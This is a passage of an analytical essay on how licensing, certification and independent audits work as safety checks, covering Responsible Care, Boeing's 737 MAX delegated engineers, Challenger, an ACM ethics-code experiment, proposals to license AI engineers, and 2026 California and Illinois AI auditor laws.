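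Companies that pledge to reduce both accidents and pollution may reduce only accidents if they have their own reasons to prevent them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that accidents bring lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and that more attention from senior managers can prevent some of them fairly cheaply. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment and may bring no profit. Outsiders should therefore put less trust in promises that a company has no reason of its own to keep, unless somebody enforces them.

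The raw figures matter more for prediction than the estimated effect. Even if the programme prevented accidents, a buyer who knew only that a plant's owner had signed up would have had reason to expect slightly more accidents there than at a non-member's plant.

### Adding an auditor

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to obtain certification from an outside body. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared accidents before and after the change, at members' facilities and at others, using data on 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. It found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Major accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result gives little support to the idea that audits make weak pledges effective.

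Results are better for OHSAS 18001, a voluntary international standard for managing workplace health and safety. Auditors can certify that a company meets it. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified American manufacturers and found that their safety performance improved after certification, with larger gains where operations were more complex and more tightly linked.

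Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, examined whether buyers can use certification to judge safety. Two companies that sell certification, and so have a commercial interest in the result, have publicised the findings. BSI reports that cases of injury and illness fell by 20% at certified organisations compared with similar uncertified workplaces. Bureau Veritas reports that the standard also attracted organisations that were already safer. This second finding is the opposite of what happened with Responsible Care, and it makes the certificate a better signal for buyers.

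An audit mainly raises p, the chance that someone catches a company breaking its promise. If F, the penalty for getting caught, stays close to zero, the expected penalty for breaking the promise does too. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, which twice gave its assessments to the regulator, the NRC. In one case, the NRC ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that industry pledges may need penalties from informed outsiders.

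The favourable figures for OHSAS 18001, like the injury record on Deepwater Horizon, do not measure the risk of an explosion. The 20% reduction is in workers' injuries and illnesses, so a buyer worried about explosions would still need evidence about pressure, heat and the condition of the barriers.

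## Boeing: engineers with authority to withhold approval

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers withhold approvals that a new aircraft needs before anyone may sell it. This is a stronger power than a chemical auditor's, because a chemical company can usually carry on without an auditor's certificate. Some proposals would give AI engineers a similar power. Boeing had hundreds of employees with authority to withhold approvals when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

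### How the FAA delegates approval

The FAA must certify every American-built aircraft before its sale or use in the United States. Its staff is too small to check every part of every design, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to qualified people in the industry. The current system dates from 2005 and works roughly as follows:

1. The FAA authorises a company that has enough experience, staff and facilities, and approves its manual of procedures.
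2. The company runs a unit of employees who act for the FAA. Boeing's has over 1,000 members, who approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts.
3. For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which tasks to delegate. It is supposed to keep the novel and safety-critical ones.
4. The company's other engineers present evidence that a design meets the rules. For a delegated task, a member of the unit decides whether it does.
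5. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues the certificate.

According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed for Congress in February 2024, the people in the unit are legally distinct from the company when they act for the FAA and must act independently of it. The company must give them enough authority and protect them from interference. It also pays them, and many do ordinary engineering work for it.

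If a delegated engineer refuses to approve something, the company can change the design, produce better evidence or take the dispute to the FAA. FAA staff told the FAA panel of cases in which Boeing and FAA managers had made agreements that overruled both the delegated engineers and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either.

This authority also differs from a doctor's licence, which remains valid when the doctor leaves a hospital. A delegated engineer's authority comes from belonging to the company's unit, so an engineer who resigns over a dangerous design gives up the power to block it.

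### How the flight-control software won approval

The most detailed account of the aircraft's approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation and received about 600,000 pages of records during that investigation.

To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing modified its 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The resulting 737 MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS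 pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks, or 87%. The House committee and other investigators concluded that the FAA should have kept some of those tasks.

Boeing also applied for approval of the MAX as a modified 737 rather than a new aircraft. The committee argues that this led designers to treat MCAS as a small, separate addition and pay too little attention to how a malfunction would affect other systems and the pilots. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing pointed regulators to the software's successful use in a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

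In 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it more power over the aircraft, but did not repeat several tests it had run on the earlier version. In June of that year, more than two years before the first crash, Boeing engineers asked what would happen if MCAS received false sensor data and whether pilots would struggle if it activated repeatedly. According to the House committee, their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did not address them adequately.

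The objections therefore seem to have stopped with colleagues at Boeing. The committee found several cases in which delegated engineers did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had tried to raise the issues within Boeing. Boeing gave some FAA officials an unclear description of MCAS and others only a limited one. The FAA first analyzed the software in detail in January 2019, after the first crash. Its draft report found that Boeing had followed the disclosure rules.

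As at Davis-Besse, hindsight may exaggerate the warning, because a large engineering project produces thousands of questions and most are harmless. But the 2016 questions were specific, and Boeing could have answered them by running a test with a false sensor reading.

The case shows two limits on formal authority. Engineers need to understand what they are approving, and the committee concluded that even the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Engineers with doubts also need a way to raise them with someone outside the project. The power to refuse individual approvals does little good if nobody has to report a danger that no single approval covers.

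### What the delegated engineers said about pressure

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its delegation unit, and over 520 members took part. Of the delegated engineers who responded, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. In their comments, they cited heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working for Boeing while acting for the FAA.

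The survey does not show how often anyone gave in to pressure. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. If the unit already had about 1,000 members in 2016, as it did by 2024, the share who had felt pressure could have been as low as 20%, but only if none of the non-respondents had felt any. As with the Deepwater Horizon survey, nobody can tell whether the figure was unusual without comparable answers from elsewhere.

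Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the survey also showed that 97% of employees understood the process for reporting undue pressure. As at the nuclear plants, a question that nearly everybody answers favourably is a poor guide to what happens at work. He also said that competitive pressure "never, never takes priority over safety".

The case of Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, casts doubt on that claim. In June 2018 he warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff were bypassing procedures, and he recommended pausing production. The reply was that quality came first and the schedule second, but Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson was well qualified, with 30 years in the US Navy, but he had no power to stop the line and retired early that August. The House committee found no evidence that the production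 problems he described contributed to either crash, so the episode is evidence about Boeing's priorities but not about the cause of the crashes.

In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA opened investigations into possible violations involving the delegation unit, according to a July letter from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Bloomberg had reported that the investigations concerned undue pressure.

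### Stated values after the crashes

After the crashes, Boeing's board set up a permanent safety committee, and the company opened a confidential reporting system called Speak Up. In 2021 Boeing moved management of the delegation unit away from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for the unit's members. In its April 2022 safety policy, Boeing wrote, "we make safety our top priority". In August 2023 it changed this to "safety is our foundation".

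The FAA panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. It asked Boeing for evidence that the company put safety above all other priorities, but did not find objective evidence that matched Boeing's description. Many employees did not know about the safety culture programme or what it was for. They distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to raise concerns with their managers, who might then have to investigate reports about their own departments.

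Executive pay gives a rough measure of how much weight the board put on safety. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022. That figure somewhat understates the incentive, because the board could also consider safety when judging each executive's performance, and long-term awards required executives to complete safety training.

The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference with delegated engineers, but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some delegated engineers described changes in their managers' behaviour after they raised concerns, or new assignments they had not asked for. The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work on the FAA's behalf.

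On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight (AviationPros, *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'*, 2024). The panel did not investigate specific accidents, so its findings do not show that weak independence contributed to this one. However, it said that serious quality problems that became public during its review increased its concern that Boeing's safety messages were not reaching the whole workforce.

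The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its response, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. In one, the panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing people outside the delegation unit, including managers, from the audits.

### The night before the Challenger launch

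The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when engineers have expertise but no veto. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how engineers from Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the shuttle's booster rockets, held an emergency teleconference with NASA on 27 January 1986. The forecast for the next morning was below freezing, and the engineers feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would fail. They argued against the launch, but managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

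Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for how organisations come to accept such warning signs when no disaster follows. On her account, the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. Barkett and colleagues add that schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so that NASA expected those who objected to show that a flight was unsafe, rather than requiring evidence that it was safe.

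If the launch had required the engineers' signature, those who wanted to launch would again have had to show that it was safe, because the engineers could have stopped it on doubt alone. The requirement might not have stopped the earlier flights, when the engineers themselves had grown used to the damage.

At NASA, the Challenger engineers' objection reached the people with the power to stop the launch, who rejected it. With MCAS, the questions seem to have stayed inside Boeing, while the regulator lacked a clear understanding of the software. A veto would have helped the Challenger engineers more than those who questioned MCAS, who first needed someone independent to investigate their concerns.

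### Culture or employment?

One explanation for the failure at Boeing is that its culture overrode a sound system. The law already required delegated engineers to be independent, so the managers who pressed them acted against its purpose. Barkett and colleagues partly agree, arguing that an internal culture under commercial pressure repeatedly overrode known concerns.

The other explanation is that the system was unsound because Boeing paid and managed the people who checked its work. The FAA had evidence of this problem before it approved the MAX. Its investigations had found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing the company instead. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 therefore barred the two most senior people in the delegation programme from advocating for Boeing. The survey that found undue pressure came ten months later.

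Employment could weaken an engineer's authority even without a bad culture. As a rough illustration, if refusing an approval carries a 20% chance of losing a promotion worth one year's pay, the expected cost is 0.2 years' pay. If approving a doubtful design carries a 1% chance of a failure that would cost the engineer ten years' pay, the expected cost is only 0.1 years' pay, so self-interest favours approval. Many engineers would refuse anyway, but the system would be relying on their conscience.

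Independence and culture can both change this result. If Boeing's managers had no say over the engineer's career, they couldn't use it to punish a refusal, and the 20% might fall to almost nothing. It might also fall if they kept that power but the culture made them seldom want to use it.

The FAA's own staff provide some evidence that employment by Boeing was not the only problem. Boeing did not pay them, yet the House committee found that senior FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of employees in the FAA's aircraft certification service said that too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Moving Boeing's engineers to a separate payroll would not have helped much if their new managers had also given way to Boeing.

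The employment explanation still seems more useful to an outsider. It explains why the problem persisted despite a legal duty of independence, a settlement and several years of safety programmes. An outsider can also check who sets an engineer's pay more easily than whether managers respect dissent. But separate pay is not enough to make an engineer independent. Someone outside the commercial project must also hear the engineer's concerns, and managers under pressure to finish the project must not be able to overturn a refusal on their own.

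### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most obvious test is to compare Boeing with other manufacturers under the same system. In 2018, four American aircraft manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. If engineers at the others had the same conflict of interest but rarely reported pressure, Boeing's culture would be the more likely cause. If levels of pressure were similar everywhere, the system would be the more likely cause. Neither investigation made this comparison. The House committee examined only Boeing's delegation programme, and the FAA panel's review covered only Boeing.

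Accident records cannot settle the question. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when manufacturers were doing much of their own certification, so flying can be very safe under delegation. But many of the aircraft in service were older designs, and safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. Fatal accidents are too rare to use for ranking four manufacturers. Researchers would have more data if they counted design faults found after approval, but they would need to allow for the complexity of each aircraft.

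Boeing's unfinished reorganisation could provide another test. The FAA panel found that some delegated engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Researchers could survey engineers about pressure before and after they moved, and compare them with colleagues who had not moved yet, much as Anderson and colleagues did with midwife licensing. Company-wide safety campaigns would reach both groups, so a larger fall in pressure among those who moved would suggest that independence reduced it.

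Boeing's unit is large enough for such a study. With about 175 replies from each group, a single survey would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 39% of one group and 25% of the other felt undue pressure. The result would be less reliable if Boeing had moved the engineers with the most supportive managers first.

Records of refusals would be better still, because they show what people did rather than how they felt. Researchers could count how often delegated engineers withheld approval and how often someone overruled them, then track their pay and assignments over the next few years. A low number of refusals could mean that the designs were good or that engineers were afraid to refuse. If engineers who refused later fell behind similar colleagues, that would be much clearer evidence of pressure. The panel asked Boeing for measures of how well its efforts to protect the unit's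 decisions were working, but Boeing provided none.

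## Software and AI engineers: ethics codes, licences and registered auditors

Boeing's flight-control software needed approval because it was part of an aircraft, but most software does not. People who write software for banks, hospitals or AI companies generally need no licence, unlike the engineers who sign the plans for a public bridge.

In 1998 the Texas engineering board recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering that it could license. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, opposed licensing, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. US examiners later introduced a national licensing examination in software, but withdrew it after few engineers sat it.

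Few engineers took up the licence, but this does not show that it would have failed to identify the careful ones. Employers could still hire unlicensed developers for nearly all software work, so in practice it was closer to a voluntary certificate. It was also useless for comparing companies because so few developers held it. If one developer in 1,000 holds a licence, the standard deviation of holding it is about 0.03, compared with 0.5 when half of them do. By the range restriction formula, a correlation of 0.5 between holding a licence and safe practice when half of developers are licensed would fall to about 0.04 when one in 1,000 is.

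### An experiment with a code of ethics

The ACM opposed licensing but has had a code of ethics since 1972. It revised the code in 2018 and describes it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code changes what developers say they would do.

The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. Everyone then considered 11 scenarios, seven based on questions that developers had posted on an online forum and four on an earlier study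 of business students. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no significant difference to the answers in any scenario, among either students or professionals. The largest gap among the professionals was in a scenario about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code picked one option, compared with 50% of those who didn't. That gap would count as significant on its own, but 11 scenarios and two groups give 22 comparisons, and about one should look significant by chance.

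One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an inspection. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals (40%) would write software to evade a test, compared with 12 of the 63 students (19%). Among the professionals, the share was 43% with the ethics code and 38% without it. Of the 105 professionals, 100 had said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation. As with personal responsibility at the nuclear plants, nearly everyone endorsed the value, so endorsing it could not predict who would act on it.

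The gap between professionals and students is too large to be due to chance, but McNamara and colleagues recruited the two groups differently. The gap is still a reason not to treat years of experience, which licensing bodies often require, as a sign of restraint.

The experiment is weaker evidence about codes in general. Both groups read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague statement of values and can't show whether either is better than nothing. The samples were also small, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. For the emissions scenario, the 95% confidence interval for the code's effect on professionals runs from a 13-point fall in the share who would cheat to a 24-point rise. Earlier research, mostly in other fields, is mixed. The paper cites six studies in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices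 and two that found no significant effect.

The choices were also hypothetical, so participants faced no deadline pressure from a manager and could not lose a job or a licence for a bad answer. Reading a code for a few minutes also provides very little of the training that a credential can involve. The result is therefore evidence against the effectiveness of a code that a company merely posts on its website, but it provides little evidence about one that a licensing board enforces.

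Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal may matter more than knowing the ethics code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal when asked afterwards would have written the software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow such news may be more careful anyway. Researchers could test whether knowing about the scandal makes a difference by describing it to a random half of a class before asking the question.

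Engineers at Volkswagen objected to the software, but to management rather than to the authorities. Knowing more about ethics would not have helped much at that point. As at Boeing, the concerns never reached anyone independent who had the power to act.

An ethics code is a poor stand-in for a technical qualification. A more direct test would give the same programming task to developers with and without a particular certificate, then have reviewers check the programs for security flaws without knowing who was certified. If 40% of the programs by uncertified developers and 30% of those by certified developers had a serious flaw, the study would need about 360 developers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This comparison would be enough for an employer who only wants to predict which developers write more secure code, but researchers would have to assign places on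 the certificate course at random to find out whether it improves anyone's code.

### A licence for AI engineers

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, proposes a licence with the enforcement that the ACM experiment lacked. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Congress or the states make it illegal to build AI without a licence.
2. A licensing body of AI engineers decides what degrees, examinations or experience applicants need, and what they must do to keep the licence.
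3. The profession writes binding codes of conduct and practice guidelines, and updates them as the technology changes.
4. Colleagues or members of the public report breaches to a professional board, which can impose a fine or probation, or suspend or revoke the licence.
5. People harmed by an AI system can sue the engineer for malpractice. The court compares the engineer's conduct with the customary standard of the profession.

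One argument for this is that AI can harm people who never bought it, just as a bridge that a city paid for can collapse under the people crossing it. Customers have little reason to pay for precautions that protect strangers, and Sharma argues that those strangers, such as people whom the police misidentify, often have little power to demand them. Engineers are also involved from the beginning, and Sharma argues that safeguards work badly when a company adds them at the end and that suing the company after the harm is too late.

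Sharma's other main argument is that licensing would give engineers more authority. Engineers today are rewarded for building quickly, and safety work slows them down. A licensed engineer could object that meeting an unreasonable deadline would breach a professional standard, and an employer who insisted would risk legal liability too. Sharma calls this a "trump card" on development decisions.

The Boeing example gives a way to see how much discipline that would take. There, refusing an approval had an expected cost of 0.2 years' pay, and approving a doubtful design had an expected cost of 0.1. Suppose that losing a licence costs an engineer ten years' pay, and let q be the chance that approving the design leads to that loss. The expected cost of approval becomes

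0.1 + 10q

which exceeds 0.2 once q is above 1%. A board that seldom investigates would leave the incentive where it was. A board that caught and struck off even a few per cent of those responsible would reverse it.

A licence would also have two advantages over the authority of Boeing's delegated engineers. Engineers would keep it when they resigned, so they would lose less by leaving. And if an engineer refused, a manager could replace them only with another licence holder, who might be more compliant but would be bound by the same standards.

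But many of Boeing's delegated engineers faced pressure despite their legal duty of independence. The protection Sharma describes also depends on a standard clear enough for an engineer to cite. A rule that every model must undergo red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, would help an engineer whose manager wanted to skip it. It would help less if the manager allowed two days for work that needed a month, unless the rule also defined adequate red-teaming. Sharma recognises this difficulty and uses it to argue that practitioners should write the rules, because legislators cannot keep them up to date.

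The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, similarly wants the standards of engineering licensure to apply to people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety. It also wants upgrades held to the same standard of care as the original launch. This rule would be useful for AI products that change often, and at Boeing it would have applied to the 2016 redesign of MCAS. Licensed engineers stand to gain work and status from a wider licensing requirement, so Larson's suspicion of market closure applies to the society's advice. Such advice can still be good, as it was with the midwife laws, which doctors promoted partly out of self-interest.

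### How far AI resembles medicine

Sharma compares AI engineers with doctors throughout her article. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt had already questioned the comparison in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He argued that AI development lacks medicine's shared aims, duties to clients, tested methods of putting principles into practice, and accountability.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, at least in principle. An AI company may want something different from the people its product affects, and its engineers work for the company. One reply is that licensing does not require a common aim, since accountants and civil engineers also have paying clients whose interests can conflict with the public's. Sharma mentions Enron, the American energy company, whose accountants made mistakes that harmed many people besides their client. The case illustrates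 why a profession needs duties to the public, but it does little to support licensing because accountancy already had licences.

The lack of tested methods is a more serious problem. Sharma replies that professions begin with crude minimum standards and refine them later. Engineers can already check training data for bias, test a system for discriminatory behaviour and attack it to find weaknesses, and these checks could form part of such a minimum. The simple precautions behind the midwife licences support her argument, but they addressed a known cause of death, and officials could count the deaths. Nobody has comparable figures for how much harm engineers prevent by following today's AI guidelines.

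The malpractice standard could make this worse. Under a customary standard, a professional who does what competent colleagues do is generally not found negligent. Sharma presents this as fair to engineers, who can't control every outcome. The same standard would also have protected a doctor in 1910 who used forceps too readily, as many colleagues did. In a young field where companies compete on speed, the custom may be to test too little, and a licence could give that custom legal standing.

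A licence would at least create accountability. Mittelstadt criticised ethical principles that nothing enforced, so the absence of boards and sanctions in AI is as much a reason to set them up as to doubt that they would work.

### Defining and testing an AI engineer

Different people choose a large AI model's training data, write the training software, run the computers, test the result and decide when to release it. A law that covered only those who write code would not cover the person who set the release date, and might not cover code that an engineer had an AI system write.

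Sharma would let the licensing body define which work requires a licence, so that the definition could change with the technology. Medicine has moved its boundaries in this way, and nurse practitioners may now do work that only doctors once did. But existing practitioners would then decide who may compete with them. A broad definition could require a student to hold a licence to adapt a small model on a laptop, while a narrow one could leave out people with real control.

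NSPE's test of direct impact on public safety excludes the student. It works well for software that controls a water plant, but less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer may not know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or to sort emergency patients. If only the person who connected the model to a hospital needed a licence, that person would be responsible for the behaviour of a system that somebody else had trained.

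It is also unclear what the examination should test. Sharma says some people build models without understanding the basic statistics needed to suit a model to its purpose. An examination in statistics could identify them, but it would probably exclude few people at frontier AI companies, which already require skill in mathematics and programming. It would therefore do more to separate careless small developers from competent ones than to distinguish between leading companies. A safety examination would be more relevant, but examiners would first have to agree on the right answers.

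Any such exam would also go out of date. Sharma replies that practitioners can revise their guidelines faster than legislators can revise a law, which is likely true. But it is harder to update the knowledge of people who have already passed. Even reactor operators, whose plants change slowly, must keep passing tests. AI engineers might need retesting at least as often on the parts of the job that change. Examiners could reduce the problem by concentrating on subjects that change little, such as statistics, record-keeping, the design of a fair test and the duty to report a danger.

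Sharma also responds to the objection that boards and executives, not engineers, decide how a company builds AI. She points to hospitals, where administrators set budgets but cannot cut them so far that doctors would have to commit malpractice. This comparison assumes that AI engineers would know when a shortage of time or staff had become dangerous, and that they would act together. Long-established standards help doctors recognise a dangerous shortage, but an AI engineer who works on one component may not see the whole system.

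### Licensing people, companies or models

A government could license companies or approve individual models instead. The three kinds of permission cover different failures:

| What needs permission | What an authority would examine | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Knowledge, experience and professional conduct | Decisions that no licence holder controls |
| A company | Management, security, staffing and procedures | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
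| A model | Test results and safeguards before release | Risks from using the model inside the company before release |

Product approval also depends on competent and independent people to judge the evidence, as the failure of the approved 737 MAX shows. Licensing people can leave gaps too, as it did at Davis-Besse, where the operators were licensed. A personal licence would do little about an AI company's weak computer security if the people responsible for security did not count as AI engineers.

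Sharma prefers personal licences partly because of competition. She argues that if the government licenses companies or products, the largest developers will find it easiest to comply, and engineers will have to work for them. A licensed engineer could leave and show the same licence to investors in a new company. This is a fair point about market power, but a company with billions of dollars of computers can create risks that a departing engineer cannot, and the case for licensing that company does not depend on who works there.

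A licence that every engineer holds can't help an outsider choose between employers, and yes-or-no approvals of companies or models have the same limit. Published test results and inspection findings would show how companies and models differ.

### What the law requires of auditors

The laws that American states passed in 2026 set conditions for the people who check AI companies, but do not license anyone to build AI. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills on independent evaluation, CIO Dive reported. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors, and *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) sets up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

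Two months earlier, on 6 July, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker had signed SB 315, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

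| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Register opens by 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Audits begin on 1 January 2028 |
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer |
| Auditor's qualifications | The team must together have the necessary knowledge and skills | The state must consider whether the staff have enough technical expertise | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
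| Auditor's independence | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, and no auditing of one's own work | No operational or management dependence on the company, and no fee that depends on the result | No financial interest in either direction, and no fee that depends on the result |

### California's register

From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to correct the violation or contest the decision. Registration is therefore a licence, unlike designation under SB 813, which is only a certification.

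The licence has almost no entry test. Applicants must list any relevant certifications they hold, but they do not need to have one. They describe their services in up to 500 words, name the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They may redact trade secrets from their procedures. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It may adopt further professional standards, so the requirements could become stricter.

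A buyer should therefore treat a registration number mainly as evidence that the auditor has accepted certain duties, some of them useful. The audit report must state whether the company followed its own safety protocols within the scope of the audit, and describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, and an auditor may not punish an employee who does so with reasonable cause.

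The independence rules also go further than Boeing's arrangements did. An audit firm may not assign people to audit work for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. While taking part in an audit, an individual may not look for or accept a job with the company. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature removed that rule, according to CalMatters. The remaining ban prevents an explicit bargain during the audit, but an auditor may still write a favourable report in the hope of a job offer and begin talks once the audit is finished.

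California treats licensed accountants differently. If they follow their own profession's standards, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This is a sensible approach, because accountants have long practice in checking whether a company's controls work as it claims, and they can lose their licences. But the accountancy examination does not test whether someone can judge a model's safeguards. The professional code requires accountants to be competent in the work they accept, and much will depend on whether firms hire AI specialists and listen to them.

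SB 813 gives more weight to expertise but puts less pressure on developers. When the state writes its criteria for verification organisations, it must consider their technical staff, methods and independence. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This process could produce some of the agreed standards that an AI licence would need. The law explicitly makes it voluntary for developers to use these organisations.

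A developer may still want an audit in case somebody sues. An early version of SB 813 would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. The final text in CalMatters makes an audit under an identified standard relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. That is probably the better rule while nobody knows how well these audits predict harm. Strong legal protection would also attract the developers most worried about lawsuits, much as Responsible Care attracted companies with dirtier plants.

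### Illinois's annual audits

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Illinois is the only state with an AI law that requires third-party audits, although independent audits are under discussion elsewhere and members of Congress have circulated a draft AI bill. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California's nor New York's main frontier AI law requires them. For now, California has rules for auditors, but Illinois, where developers must hire them, has no register of them.

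The auditor checks whether a company complies with the law, which requires it to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The company chooses much of the plan's content, so one that faithfully follows a weak plan could get a better audit than one that sometimes breaks an ambitious plan. Still, the auditor can compare the company's conduct with its published plan, which an outsider who only reads the plan cannot do.

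The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for them. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to examine whether those people have enough authority and resources. If auditors take this seriously, their reports could include details that a list of job titles would not, such as whether a head of safety has ever delayed a release. Because the requirement covers senior staff, the reports may show little about whether an ordinary engineer can withhold approval.

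People who can do this work may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The Illinois wording allows for this because it concerns the auditing organisation's experience of employing or contracting experts. It does not require any particular team member to hold a degree, certificate or licence.

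The client also chooses and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the findings, but the Illinois General Assembly's audit clause does not require a company to change auditors periodically or explain why it dropped one. Few companies meet the threshold. An audit firm with four such clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income from these audits if one left, which gives each client considerable influence. Freidson's observation about professionals with few and powerful clients applies almost as well to these auditors as to salaried engineers.

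Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit rule applies only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. As with the audits of Responsible Care, somebody is more likely to discover a broken promise, but breaking it costs the company little unless it also brings bad publicity or loses customers.

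The state may not learn everything the auditor finds. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the authorities. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Some redactions are necessary, because details of a security weakness would help attackers. But the company makes the redactions, and the attorney general would have to use the redacted copy to decide whether to sue.

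### Why inspectors come first

Regulating auditors avoids several of the objections to licensing AI engineers. It is much easier to define who sells audits than who builds AI. The law would not have to stop a student from experimenting or decide which of a thousand employees is responsible for a model. Accountancy also already has rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and signed reports that AI auditors could use.

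There may also be a political reason. A register places little burden on AI companies, while a licence for their engineers would restrict whom they could hire and give those engineers a reason to refuse instructions, so the companies would have more cause to resist it.

An auditor's credential is weaker evidence about a developer than an engineer's would be, because the auditor only visits the company. The chemical industry's experience also gives little reason to expect much from an audit alone. Illinois requires large developers to be audited, so having an audit will not distinguish them from each other, and any useful differences will be in what the auditors report.

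The auditors will also have less power than Boeing's delegated engineers had. Illinois audits are annual and do not have to come before a release, so an auditor may describe a failure in a model that customers have already used for months.

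## Self-driving cars: safety claims at Uber and Cruise

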